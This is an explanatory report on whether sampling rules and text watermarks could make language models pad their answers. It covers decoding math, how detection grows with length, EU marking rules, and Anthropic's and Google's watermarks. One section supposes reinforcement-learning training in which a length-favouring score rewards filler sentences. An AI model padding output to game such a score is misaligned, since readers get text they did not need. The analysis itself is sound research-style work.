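# Can watermarking and other sampling rules make a language model pad its answers?

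## What would it mean for a sampling rule to make a model pad its answers?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A decoding rule then uses those probabilities to pick one token. A developer can quickly change the decoding rule without changing the weights.

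*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duty to mark machine-written content took effect in August 2026, and that Anthropic then disclosed that its new Claude models would carry a watermark. The watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, created with a secret key, that a detector with the key can find. This type of watermark is a decoding rule, meaning that it acts when the model picks each token. People have complained for much longer that AI assistants write more than anyone asked for. Whether a decoding rule could help cause this depends on how picking tokens relates to stopping, and on whether a rule outside the model's weights can ever change them.

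### Picking a token

After the words "The study found that", a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The decoding rule picks one token from this next-token distribution, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the rule picks a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The stop token has a probability at every step, like any other token, and the model learns when to make it likely because developers add one to the end of each training text (Barolo, 2026).

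Suppose a user has asked for the largest planet in the solar system and the model has written "The largest planet is Jupiter." The probabilities for the next token are 0.40 for "It", 0.25 for "Its", 0.20 for the stop token, 0.10 for "With" and 0.05 for "Fun" (as in "Fun fact"). Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but five are enough to show what the usual rules do.

Plain sampling draws each token with exactly these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a strip cut into pieces, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "It". Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the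 most probable tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and deletes the rest. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that top-p is preferable because a fixed k includes nonsensical tokens when the model is nearly certain and excludes good ones when many are plausible.

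| Rule | "It" | "Its" | Stop token | "With" | "Fun" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.227 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.298 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.471 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.421 | 0.263 | 0.211 | 0.105 | 0 |

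*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes temperature from truncation rules because temperature never removes a token from the candidates. Truncation with k = 2 removes the end token here, so the answer cannot end at this point.

The rules also interact. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) documents the order in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, which applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and then draws a token at random. In the example, top-p at 0.8 on its own keeps three tokens, including the stop token. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, "It" and "Its" together have a probability of 0.81, so top-p deletes the stop token.

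The effect of a sampling rule at a given position depends on the entropy there, a measure of how much real choice the model has. For the five tokens above, the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p gives about 2.04 bits, slightly more than an even choice among four. After "2 + 2 =" the entropy is close to zero, and most rules will produce the same token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts that case with "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do and a random number determines which one appears. Entropy at the end of a sentence can be high or low, and it is low when the answer is plainly finished or plainly unfinished. A decoding rule has the most influence on length where stopping is one of several plausible options.

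### From stopping to length

Let h be the probability that the model stops at the end of a sentence, and suppose for simplicity that h is the same at every sentence end. The chance that the answer has exactly n sentences is (1 − h)^(n−1) × h, and the average number of sentences is 1/h. Halving h from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore doubles the average length from 5 sentences to 10.

So lowering h, the probability of stopping at a sentence end, from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the average length of an answer. The same drop in h adds more length when h is already small. Going from 0.20 to 0.19 adds about a quarter of a sentence, while going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds five sentences. Long answers also become more common. About 11% of answers run past ten sentences at h = 0.2, and about 35% do at h = 0.1. None of the rules in the table refers to length, but a rule can still affect it by changing h. In the planet example,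 a temperature of 0.5 lowers h from 0.2 to 0.145, which would lengthen the average answer from 5 sentences to 6.9 if h were the same at every sentence end.

Real stopping probabilities vary from one position to the next, so 1/h helps in thinking about length but doesn't predict it. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that the basic mechanism can occur by constructing a model that always finishes under plain sampling but never finishes under greedy decoding, top-k or top-p. The model ranks the stop token last at every step, so a rule that drops even one token drops the stop token. The paper also measures how often similar failures occurred in models that weren't designed to produce them. Under plain sampling, every text from two small recurrent networks ended within 1,500 tokens. Greedy decoding exceeded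 that limit on about 12% of prompts with one network and 1.5% with the other, while top-k and top-p did so on a small fraction of 1%. The smallest version of GPT-2 reached a 500-token limit on 38% of prompts under greedy decoding.

These models were completing Wikipedia passages, and the runaway examples that Welleck and colleagues print mostly repeat a phrase over and over. We can learn very little about a 2026 assistant from the percentages, but we do know from them that a decoding rule can change length while the weights stay fixed. A rule can also shorten answers. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes one that raises only the stop token's score, once an answer has run on for a while and the entropy is high enough. Under greedy decoding, its output is always the original answer cut short.

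The evidence from current models on the link between stopping and length has two weaknesses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, lengthened the answers of four open-weight models more than tenfold, using hidden instructions, fine-tuning and three other interventions, and found that the average stop-token probability fell sharply. None of the five interventions was a decoding rule. The measure is also partly circular. They used greedy decoding, so an answer that ends by itself contains exactly one step at which the stop token was the most probable choice. Averaging that step over a longer answer lowers the average by arithmetic alone.

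*Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that a model's tendency to stop is in its weights. The researchers made errors on the stop token count for more during training, which let them control the length of summaries without changing the decoding rule, often with no loss of quality.

### What counts as padding

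Padding here means visible text that someone could remove without loss to the reader. A ten-sentence answer is not padded if the reader needed all ten sentences. Whether text counts as padding therefore depends on the reader and the request, which makes padding harder to measure, and researchers have dealt with this difficulty in different ways.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. They read through verbose answers that were also at least partly wrong and found five patterns: repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, vagueness, needless detail and needless formatting. One model, asked for the size of a dataset, replied that it was very large, when the right answer was 3029. This case suggests that some of the answers they count as verbose are as much inadequate as too long.

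In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts, meaning the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They then counted how many characters longer a model's reply was. For the prompt "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the minimal answer is "Jupiter". GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only that word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added the diameter, comparisons with Earth and, in one case, the Great Red Spot.

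A sentence giving Jupiter's diameter when the user didn't ask for it is padding under the second definition but not the first, because cutting it would lose meaning. The second definition is closer to what people mean when they complain about padding, but it only works where a short answer is obviously enough. An essay or a medical explanation may have no agreed minimal answer. For this reason, Borisov and colleagues restrict their prompts to unclear messages, single facts and one-line coding tasks, and they concede that their minimal answers are still somewhat subjective.

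Raw length is a poor measure of padding. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the length of models' answers with that of the reference answers in several datasets. The ratio was between one and three for the GPT-3 family and reached more than ten for Llama 3.1 and Phi-3. A ratio of ten is suspicious, especially where the reference answer is a few words, but it doesn't identify which sentences a reader could do without. If the ratio rises after a change to a model, the extra length could be padding or better explanation.

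Many models write reasoning text before they answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens even when the reply is one word. This text adds delay and expense, and a sampling rule may well affect its length, but it does not pad the visible answer. Borisov and colleagues leave it out of the count wherever the provider reports it separately.

In their test, they set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, which holds the decoding rule roughly constant. The typical excess still differed between models by a factor of ten or more, and most of that difference presumably comes from training.

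### How a rule outside the weights could matter

A decoding rule that operates only while text is being written doesn't change the model's weights. It can affect the rest of an answer, because each token it picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next distribution. For example, if the rule picks "Fun" early in an answer, a fun fact is hard to avoid. But if the developer then switches the rule off, the next answer comes from the same distributions as before. Zhang and colleagues at Apple make the same distinction between decoding settings, which reweight a fixed distribution, and training on sampled text, which changes the distribution. A decoding rule can therefore change the model only if the text it produced, or a score computed on that text, is used in training.

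That leaves three routes from a rule to a padded answer.

- **Direct lengthening.** The rule lowers the chance of stopping, or steers the text somewhere that takes longer to finish, while the model writes. Anthropic's assurance that its watermark "produces no extra tokens" is about this route.
- **Imitation.** A developer trains a model on text that the rule helped to produce, and the model learns the lengths in that text along with everything else.
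- **Reward.** A developer scores sampled text and trains the model towards higher scores, and the score happens to favour longer text.

Imitation usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The training adjusts the weights to make each token of each example more probable, including the stop token. In the simplified picture above, the best-fitting h is the number of stops divided by the number of sentence ends, which is one over the average number of sentences per example. Ten-sentence examples give h = 0.1. If the planet model's answers at temperature 0.5 averaged 6.9 sentences, a model trained on them would learn a stopping probability of 0.145 and would also average 6.9 sentences under plain sampling. Imitation therefore adds length only if something has already lengthened the examples or shifted them away from what the model being trained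 would have written.

When the examples come from another model, training on them is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that classic distillation pulls the student's whole next-token distribution towards the teacher's, while fine-tuning on the teacher's text is a less resource-intensive version that uses only the tokens the teacher sampled. A decoding rule directly affects which tokens are sampled, but the teacher's full probabilities are normally taken before the rule is applied, so in classic distillation the rule can only influence which passages the student trains on.

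In on-policy distillation, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it, the student instead writes complete responses, called rollouts, and the teacher supplies a target distribution at every position the student reached. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) motivates this by noting that a student trained only to continue the teacher's text must continue its own once in use. Because the student writes the responses, its decoding rule determines which positions the teacher corrects.

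In the reward route, the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning, sampling rollouts y for a prompt x, giving each a score R(x, y), and adjusting the weights to raise the average score, J = E[R(x, y)]. Suppose the score includes c points for every sentence, either by design or because what it measures accumulates with length, as the evidence for a watermark does. In the simplified model, that part of J equals c/h. It grows without limit as h falls towards zero, and only a competing penalty or a cap on length will stop it. An ordinary score also applies to the whole rollout and, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* points out, does not distinguish the token choices that earned it. A sentence that only makes the answer longer therefore gets the same credit as one the reader needed.

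## Why is a watermark easier to detect in a longer text?

A watermark only slightly biases each choice of word, so a single word is weak evidence. A detector adds up this evidence over the whole text and compares the total with what chance would produce. A longer text is easier to detect because it contains more evidence. But words differ in how much evidence they add, so a demand for detectable text would encourage some kinds of padding more than others.

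### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that later researchers have built on or used as a baseline. In its simplest form, the scheme picks each token as follows.

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random, though the same token always gives the same number.
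3. A random number generator started from that number divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
4. The program samples the next token from the green list only.

In the private version, the hash also uses a secret key. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text, without running the model, and count the green tokens. If the two lists are the same size, a person who knows nothing about them will choose a green token about half the time. The chance of choosing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536.

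This "hard" version damages the text wherever one next token is nearly certain. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the program can't write it. The "soft" version therefore adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token instead of forbidding the red ones. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before the scores are converted to probabilities. With δ = 2, this multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4 before rescaling.

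Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, and only "grey" is green. The soft watermark raises the probability of "grey" to 88%. If a red token instead has a probability of 99% and the only alternative is green, the watermark lowers the red token's probability only to 93%. The watermark therefore has less effect when one token is already very likely.

### The test

Let G be the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens and γ the share of green tokens expected by chance. The detector computes

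z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if z is above 4, which would happen by chance for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

If γ = 0.5 and 60% of the tokens in a marked text are green, a 200-token text has 120 green tokens, 20 more than expected by chance, and z is 2.8. A 400-token text has 240, a surplus of 40, and z is 4. z rises because doubling the length doubles the surplus but increases the standard deviation only by a factor of √2. For γ = 0.5, z = 2(r − 0.5)√T, where r is the green rate and T is the number of tokens, so a text with half the surplus per token has to be four times as long to reach the same z. At a green rate of 0.55, z doesn't reach 4 until 1,600 tokens.

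These values are averages, so when z averages 4, about half the texts fall short of the threshold. Texts with a green rate of 0.6 would need to be nearly 800 tokens long for the detector to catch 95% of them.

A green rate of 0.6 is low for the soft green list. With δ = 2 and a small 2022 model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average of about 160 green tokens in 200, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. With δ = 1, only 76.7% passed. In most of the texts that failed, the model had little choice of tokens, as in memorised news copy and strings of dates and times in a fixed format.

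*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measures the effect of length for a different watermark, designed for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks). The researchers generated texts of 350 tokens and scored only the opening of each. With one model and a threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, they caught 32.7% of marked texts from the first 50 tokens and 53.8% from the first 100. Since these were the same texts cut at different points, the writing itself can't explain much of the difference.

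Some watermarks also carry a message, such as a user's identifier, and reading that message takes more evidence than detecting whether a watermark is present. *Look It Up* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test such schemes on texts of about 200 tokens, and calls it an open challenge to mark shorter texts reliably.

### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

Google watermarks the output of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a knockout tournament between candidate tokens.

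1. A program hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key to get a seed.
2. The seed fixes several scoring functions. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss.
3. The program draws candidates from the model's own distribution, eight of them if there are three functions. A probable token may appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair the one with the higher score under the first function survives, and a coin toss settles ties.
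5. The four survivors meet under the second function and the last two under the third. The winner becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because watermarked sampling tends to choose tokens with high scores.

A score of 1 plays the same part as a green token, so the green rate for a single round is the probability that the winner scores 1. If the two candidates are the same token, this probability is one half. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so the probability is three quarters. The two candidates are the same token with probability Σp², the sum of the squared token probabilities. The expected green rate is therefore 3/4 − ¼Σp². *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to relate detection to entropy.

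| Choice open to the model | Expected green rate, one round |
| --- | --- |
| One certain token | 0.50 |
| Two tokens at 72% and 28% | 0.60 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.625 |
| Five equally likely tokens | 0.70 |
| Very many equally likely tokens | close to 0.75 |

Dathathri and colleagues usually run 30 rounds, which gives the detector 30 scores per token. The later rounds add less, because each round uses up some of the entropy. They name length and entropy as the two main factors in detection. They add that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also lower entropy. If so, detecting the same watermark takes more text from an assistant trained this way than from the base models that researchers used in 2023.

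Most positions in ordinary text leave little choice of next token. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports that a single token has more than half the probability in about 90% of the next-token distributions of popular open-weight models. *WaterMod* (2025) finds lower entropy in mathematics and code than in ordinary web text.

### Distorting and distortion-free marks

The soft green list changes what the model tends to write, even on average over all possible keys. In the example above, the model gave one token a probability of 99%. The other token's probability rises from 1% to about 2.3% when averaged over the four ways of colouring the two tokens. Rare and possibly wrong tokens become more common, and a larger δ makes this worse.

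Tournament sampling with two candidates per match avoids this. The scores come from coin tosses that are independent of the model, so each candidate is equally likely to win when averaged over all keys. The winner therefore has the same distribution as a single ordinary draw. *TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a distortion-free scheme, in which every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the secret key. This includes the stop token.

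The argument fails with three candidates per match. If two of the three are the same token, that token should win two times in three, but it wins only seven times in twelve because the duplicates share one score. Dathathri and colleagues offer this distorting version for cases where detection matters more than quality, since it leaves a stronger watermark.

A watermark can preserve each token's probability and still change the probability of a whole response. If the same four tokens come up twice, the seed and scores are the same both times, which can push the text into a loop. To address this, SynthID-Text switches the watermark off whenever a context recurs. In Google's configuration, each complete response then has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over keys.

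Both kinds of watermark are easier to detect in longer texts. A distorting watermark can get more signal from each token, with some loss of quality, whereas a distortion-free one depends entirely on the entropy already in the model's predictions.

### Which extra words would help?

Suppose a model has written a 120-token answer with a green rate of 0.6. The answer has 72 green tokens, 12 more than expected by chance, and z is 2.2. The effect of adding text on z depends on the green rate of the added text.

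| Green rate of the added text | z after 80 more tokens | Added tokens needed for z = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | no amount is enough |
| 0.55 | 2.3 | about 1,230 |
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 280 |
| 0.65 | 3.4 | about 132 |
| 0.70 | 4.0 (just under) | about 83 |

Reaching the detection threshold with more text of the same kind would more than triple the length of the answer. Text with a green rate of 0.7 would reach it in 83 tokens, which is a short paragraph. Completely predictable filler lowers z because it adds to the standard deviation but not to the surplus. A short addition raises z only if its surplus per token is more than half the average so far, which here means a green rate above 0.55.

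A pressure for detectability would therefore favour additions that the model could have worded in many ways, such as an invented example, a comparison or a descriptive aside, because these raise z. Stock phrases add little. After "Let me know if you have", for example, the next few words are close to certain and carry almost no watermark. Restating the user's question is not much better, since the model is mostly copying. Repeating a phrase word for word may add nothing, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that the detector count a repeated sequence only once.

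If a demand for detectable text were lengthening a model's answers, the extra text should have higher entropy than the rest, and stock openings and closings should stay the same or shrink. This pattern would be suggestive at best, because plenty of ordinary padding is freely worded too. The fun fact about Jupiter's Great Red Spot fits the pattern, for example, but models offer such facts without any watermark. A convincing test would have to compare two models that differ only in whether detectability played a part in their training.

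*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, uses a distortion-free method called Gumbel-max sampling. The key assigns each token a random number R between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Unmarked text of T tokens has an average detection score of T. Marked text scores at least T + 0.645H on average, where H is the total entropy of the text. The surplus comes from the model's free choice between tokens, so filler that involves no such choice adds only noise, as with the green list.

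But their detector can filter out much of that noise by giving less weight to low-entropy tokens and searching for marked stretches inside a longer document. When they placed 400 marked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text, a test on the whole document was no longer significant at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still found the mark clearly at 12,000 tokens. Predictable filler does much less harm against a detector like this, so there would be less reason to shorten stock phrases, although they still wouldn't help detection.

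The figure of 83 tokens is also optimistic for a distortion-free mark. With one tournament round, a green rate of 0.7 requires as much randomness at every position as a choice among five equally likely tokens. If one token has more than half the probability at 90% of positions, the average green rate stays below 0.7 even if the other positions are completely unconstrained. A soft green list with a large δ could easily reach that rate, but it could probably also mark the original 120 tokens well enough to detect.

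### Getting more signal from the same length

A 120-token answer passes the threshold without any added text if its green rate is about 0.68. A provider who wants detectable text can therefore strengthen the signal in each token instead of adding tokens, and researchers made considerable progress on this in 2026.

Chen, Hu and colleagues propose TTMark, a method that marks pairs of tokens. At each step, it computes the probabilities of all likely two-token continuations and applies an existing distortion-free scheme to them, treating each pair as a single token. When entropy is low, the signal from one choice grows roughly in proportion to its entropy. A pair has about twice the entropy of one token, and there are half as many pairs as tokens, so the total signal stays the same. The noise falls by a factor of √2 because it comes from half as many choices. The z-score therefore rises by a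 factor of √2, the same gain as doubling the length of the text.

The measured gain is close to this. The tests used text from a small Llama model and a threshold set to flag 1 unmarked text in 100,000. At 200 tokens, SynthID-Text alone caught 50.3% of marked texts, and SynthID-Text with TTMark caught 73.2%. At 400 tokens, SynthID-Text alone caught 80.1%. Under the cautious sampling settings recommended for another model, which left an average of about 1.4 candidate tokens at each position, TTMark raised detection from 8% to 20% of marked texts.

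Chen, Wu and colleagues get a smaller gain by weakening each round of the tournament, because a strong early round uses up entropy that the later rounds need. In every round they mix 80% of the marked distribution with 20% of the original one, which keeps the scheme distortion-free. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, this raised the detection rate for a Llama model's 150-token texts from 68.3% to 74.5%. Without the change, increasing the length from 150 to 250 tokens raised the rate to 88.4%, so the extra length helped more in this comparison.

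A better detector can find stronger evidence of a watermark in the same text. Sander and colleagues lowered the typical p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 160 million when they estimated entropy with the largest model they tried. A much smaller model lowered it to about 1 in 1.6 million. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a detector for SynthID-Text that gives more weight to the early rounds, because the mark is strongest there, and catches more marked texts at the same false-positive rate.

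How far could this go? He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive the lowest miss rate that any scheme can achieve. If α is the permitted false-positive rate and P(x) is the probability that the model writes the complete text x, a distortion-free scheme must miss at least

Σ max(P(x) − α, 0),

summed over all possible texts. Only texts with a probability above α contribute. Suppose an answer contains k free choices between two equally likely words, so that each version has a probability of 1 in 2^k. At α = 3 in 100,000, the bound falls to zero once k reaches 16. A single tournament round followed by the z-test would need 256 such choices just to bring the average z to 4.

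He and colleagues stress that their optimal schemes work on whole texts, are mainly theoretical, and must be adapted for a real model, which writes one token at a time. Even so, the gap between 16 and 256 suggests that present methods leave a lot of signal unused, and that it isn't mathematically necessary for a provider to lengthen an answer of ordinary size.

Other work suggests that length also helps when each token has little entropy. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) finds that tightly constrained writing tasks can have enough entropy across the whole output to carry a watermark, even when individual tokens seem to have too little. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) study watermarks that nobody without the key can detect and that survive random word substitutions.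 Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens whose entropy grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The new scheme needs only about one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, but still over a sufficiently long stretch of text.

The bound is severe for very short answers. If a model answers "Jupiter" with a probability of 95% and the permitted false-positive rate is 1%, every distortion-free scheme will miss at least 94% of its answers, whatever detector it uses. A provider who insisted on detecting that answer would have to make the model's output less predictable, most obviously by making it longer. By He and colleagues' definition, this is a distortion because it changes which answers the model gives. Training that rewards detectability could still lead to longer answers in this way, although a distortion-free decoding rule by definition could not.

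## Do marking rules give providers a reason to lengthen text?

European rules give providers a weak reason to lengthen answers that are already long, and no reason to lengthen short ones. Providers must mark their text and offer a way to detect the mark, but the law sets no detection rate, and the code of practice that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have signed exempts texts under 200 tokens. If the law required providers to detect every answer, however short, they would have a strong reason to make their answers longer.

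### What the law and the Code require

Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a generative AI system on the EU market under their own name must ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

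The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give a non-binding interpretation of the duty to mark AI output. They exclude source code and short outputs such as single words and image captions. They also exclude an AI agent's intermediate reasoning, so marking gives providers no reason to lengthen it. The Guidelines define reliability as being able to tell the system's output from other content under normal conditions, but set no numerical threshold. A provider doesn't have to use a technique that isn't yet available, but a provider that marks its text without offering any means of detection does not comply.

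The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under Sub-measure 1.1.2, signatories put an imperceptible watermark on everything except "very short text", which the glossary defines as under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose this threshold because they judged current techniques to have at least basic reliability from that length. They expect it to fall as methods improve.

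The drafters also accept that a watermark may be less reliable in a text just over 200 tokens than in a very long one. To compensate, they let providers restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Signatories must measure how accuracy varies with length and show low error rates, but the Code doesn't define "low". Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own benchmarks. They must also make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, for example by using a common access method so that one tool can query several companies' detectors.

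### How Anthropic marks Claude's text

Anthropic watermarks text with a version of SynthID-Text that it says changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide to all text from supported models, including text that customers get through other companies' cloud services. Users can't turn it off.

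This is more than the rules require. For example, Anthropic marks translations, which the Guidelines treat as exempt, and its help page mentions no exception for answers under 200 tokens.

The mark is sparser in factual passages, where the model has little choice of words. If a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the mark can only be in the corrections. Code carries less of it than ordinary prose, although comments leave some room for it. Anthropic warns that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal.

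The watermark may also be unreliable in text from six older models (Claude Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Lowering the temperature leaves less entropy for a watermark, but it does so in every model, so the cause may be in how Anthropic runs these six.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers. When Nemecek and colleagues did their study in September, no public tool could test Claude's watermark, so they tested the published version of SynthID-Text.

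### How well detection works around 200 tokens

Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in its distortion-free configuration on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one marked and one unmarked answer from the same random seed. As a control, they generated a second unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much two ordinary answers differ by chance. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem.

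| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose: change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: win rate of marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: marked samples that pass their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: unmarked samples that pass their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose: marked texts detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
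| Prose: marked texts detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Prose: AUROC at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Code: AUROC at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another model. The win rate comes from a model that compared marked and unmarked answers without labels showing which was which. AUROC is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts.

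The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than changing the seed did. On code, it lowered Llama's correctness by 3.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, but did not measurably lower Gemma's.

The detector missed about six in ten marked texts at 200 tokens and more than four in ten at 400. If every text carried the same signal per token, the square-root rule for z predicts that doubling the length would raise the detection rate from 39% to just over 70%. The actual gain was smaller, probably because texts differ in entropy and the more predictable ones gain little from extra length. The detector was a simple one that averages the raw scores, and a trained detector might do better.

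Detection on code was close to chance at every length. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's code samples reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a compliance problem because they consider code subject to the same duty as other text. But the Guidelines exclude source code, which may include comments that form an integral part of it. So a provider has little legal reason to pad code with comments to make the watermark detectable.

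These rates are for unedited text, and people often edit a model's output. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a one-round tournament watermark in which an editor replaces random tokens. The score for each token depends on that token and the four before it, so a token still counts as evidence only if the editor leaves all five alone. If the editor replaces 10% of tokens, the chance of this is 0.9⁵, so the average signal falls to 59% of its original strength. The length needed varies with the inverse square of the signal, so a text must be about 2.9 times as long to give the same evidence.

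Their detector can report that the evidence supports a watermark, that it doesn't, or that the result is inconclusive. When 10% of tokens were replaced, it reported support for the watermark in 23.9% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long and 89.9% of those that were 3,200 tokens long. The 89.9% is about as high as it could go, because they set the detector to wrongly rule out the watermark in up to 10% of marked texts. At 200 tokens, two-thirds of the results were inconclusive.

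Delbianco and colleagues conclude that the length at which signatories must apply a watermark differs from the length at which the watermark becomes good evidence. They warn regulators not to treat the duty to mark text as a guarantee of detection, especially since short texts, such as a review or a single message, are the most likely to be disputed. The exact percentages depend on artificial token probabilities and would differ for real text. The simulation also leaves out paraphrasing, which would probably damage the watermark more than replacing random words. But the basic point seems right to the extent that Nemecek and colleagues found weak detection at 200 tokens even without editing.

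### Which way the incentives point

Near the threshold, the Code gives providers a slight reason to keep answers short. Suppose a model's answer is 120 tokens long. A provider that has signed the Code doesn't have to watermark it. If the provider pads the answer to 280 tokens, it must watermark the text, and a detector like the one above would miss it about half the time, so the padded answer may lower the provider's detection rate.

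I wouldn't expect this to shorten many answers in practice.

A watermark of this kind takes almost no work to apply, and a provider that marks all of its output, as Anthropic does, saves no work when an answer falls under the threshold. At most, it avoids being held to a detection rate for that answer.

Above 200 tokens, providers have more reason to keep text short than to lengthen it. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, going from 200 to 400 tokens raised detection by 17 to 20 percentage points, but it also doubles the text that the provider has to generate and the user has to read. Providers can get a similar gain without longer text, for example by marking tokens in pairs, as TTMark does. The Code also lets providers supplement the watermark by logging their output and checking submitted text against the log.

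Longer answers may not improve the results a provider has to report, because signatories must test their detectors on content of various lengths. If a detector catches 39% of 200-token texts and 57% of 400-token texts, making the model's average answer longer changes neither figure. It would only raise the average detection rate across everything the model writes.

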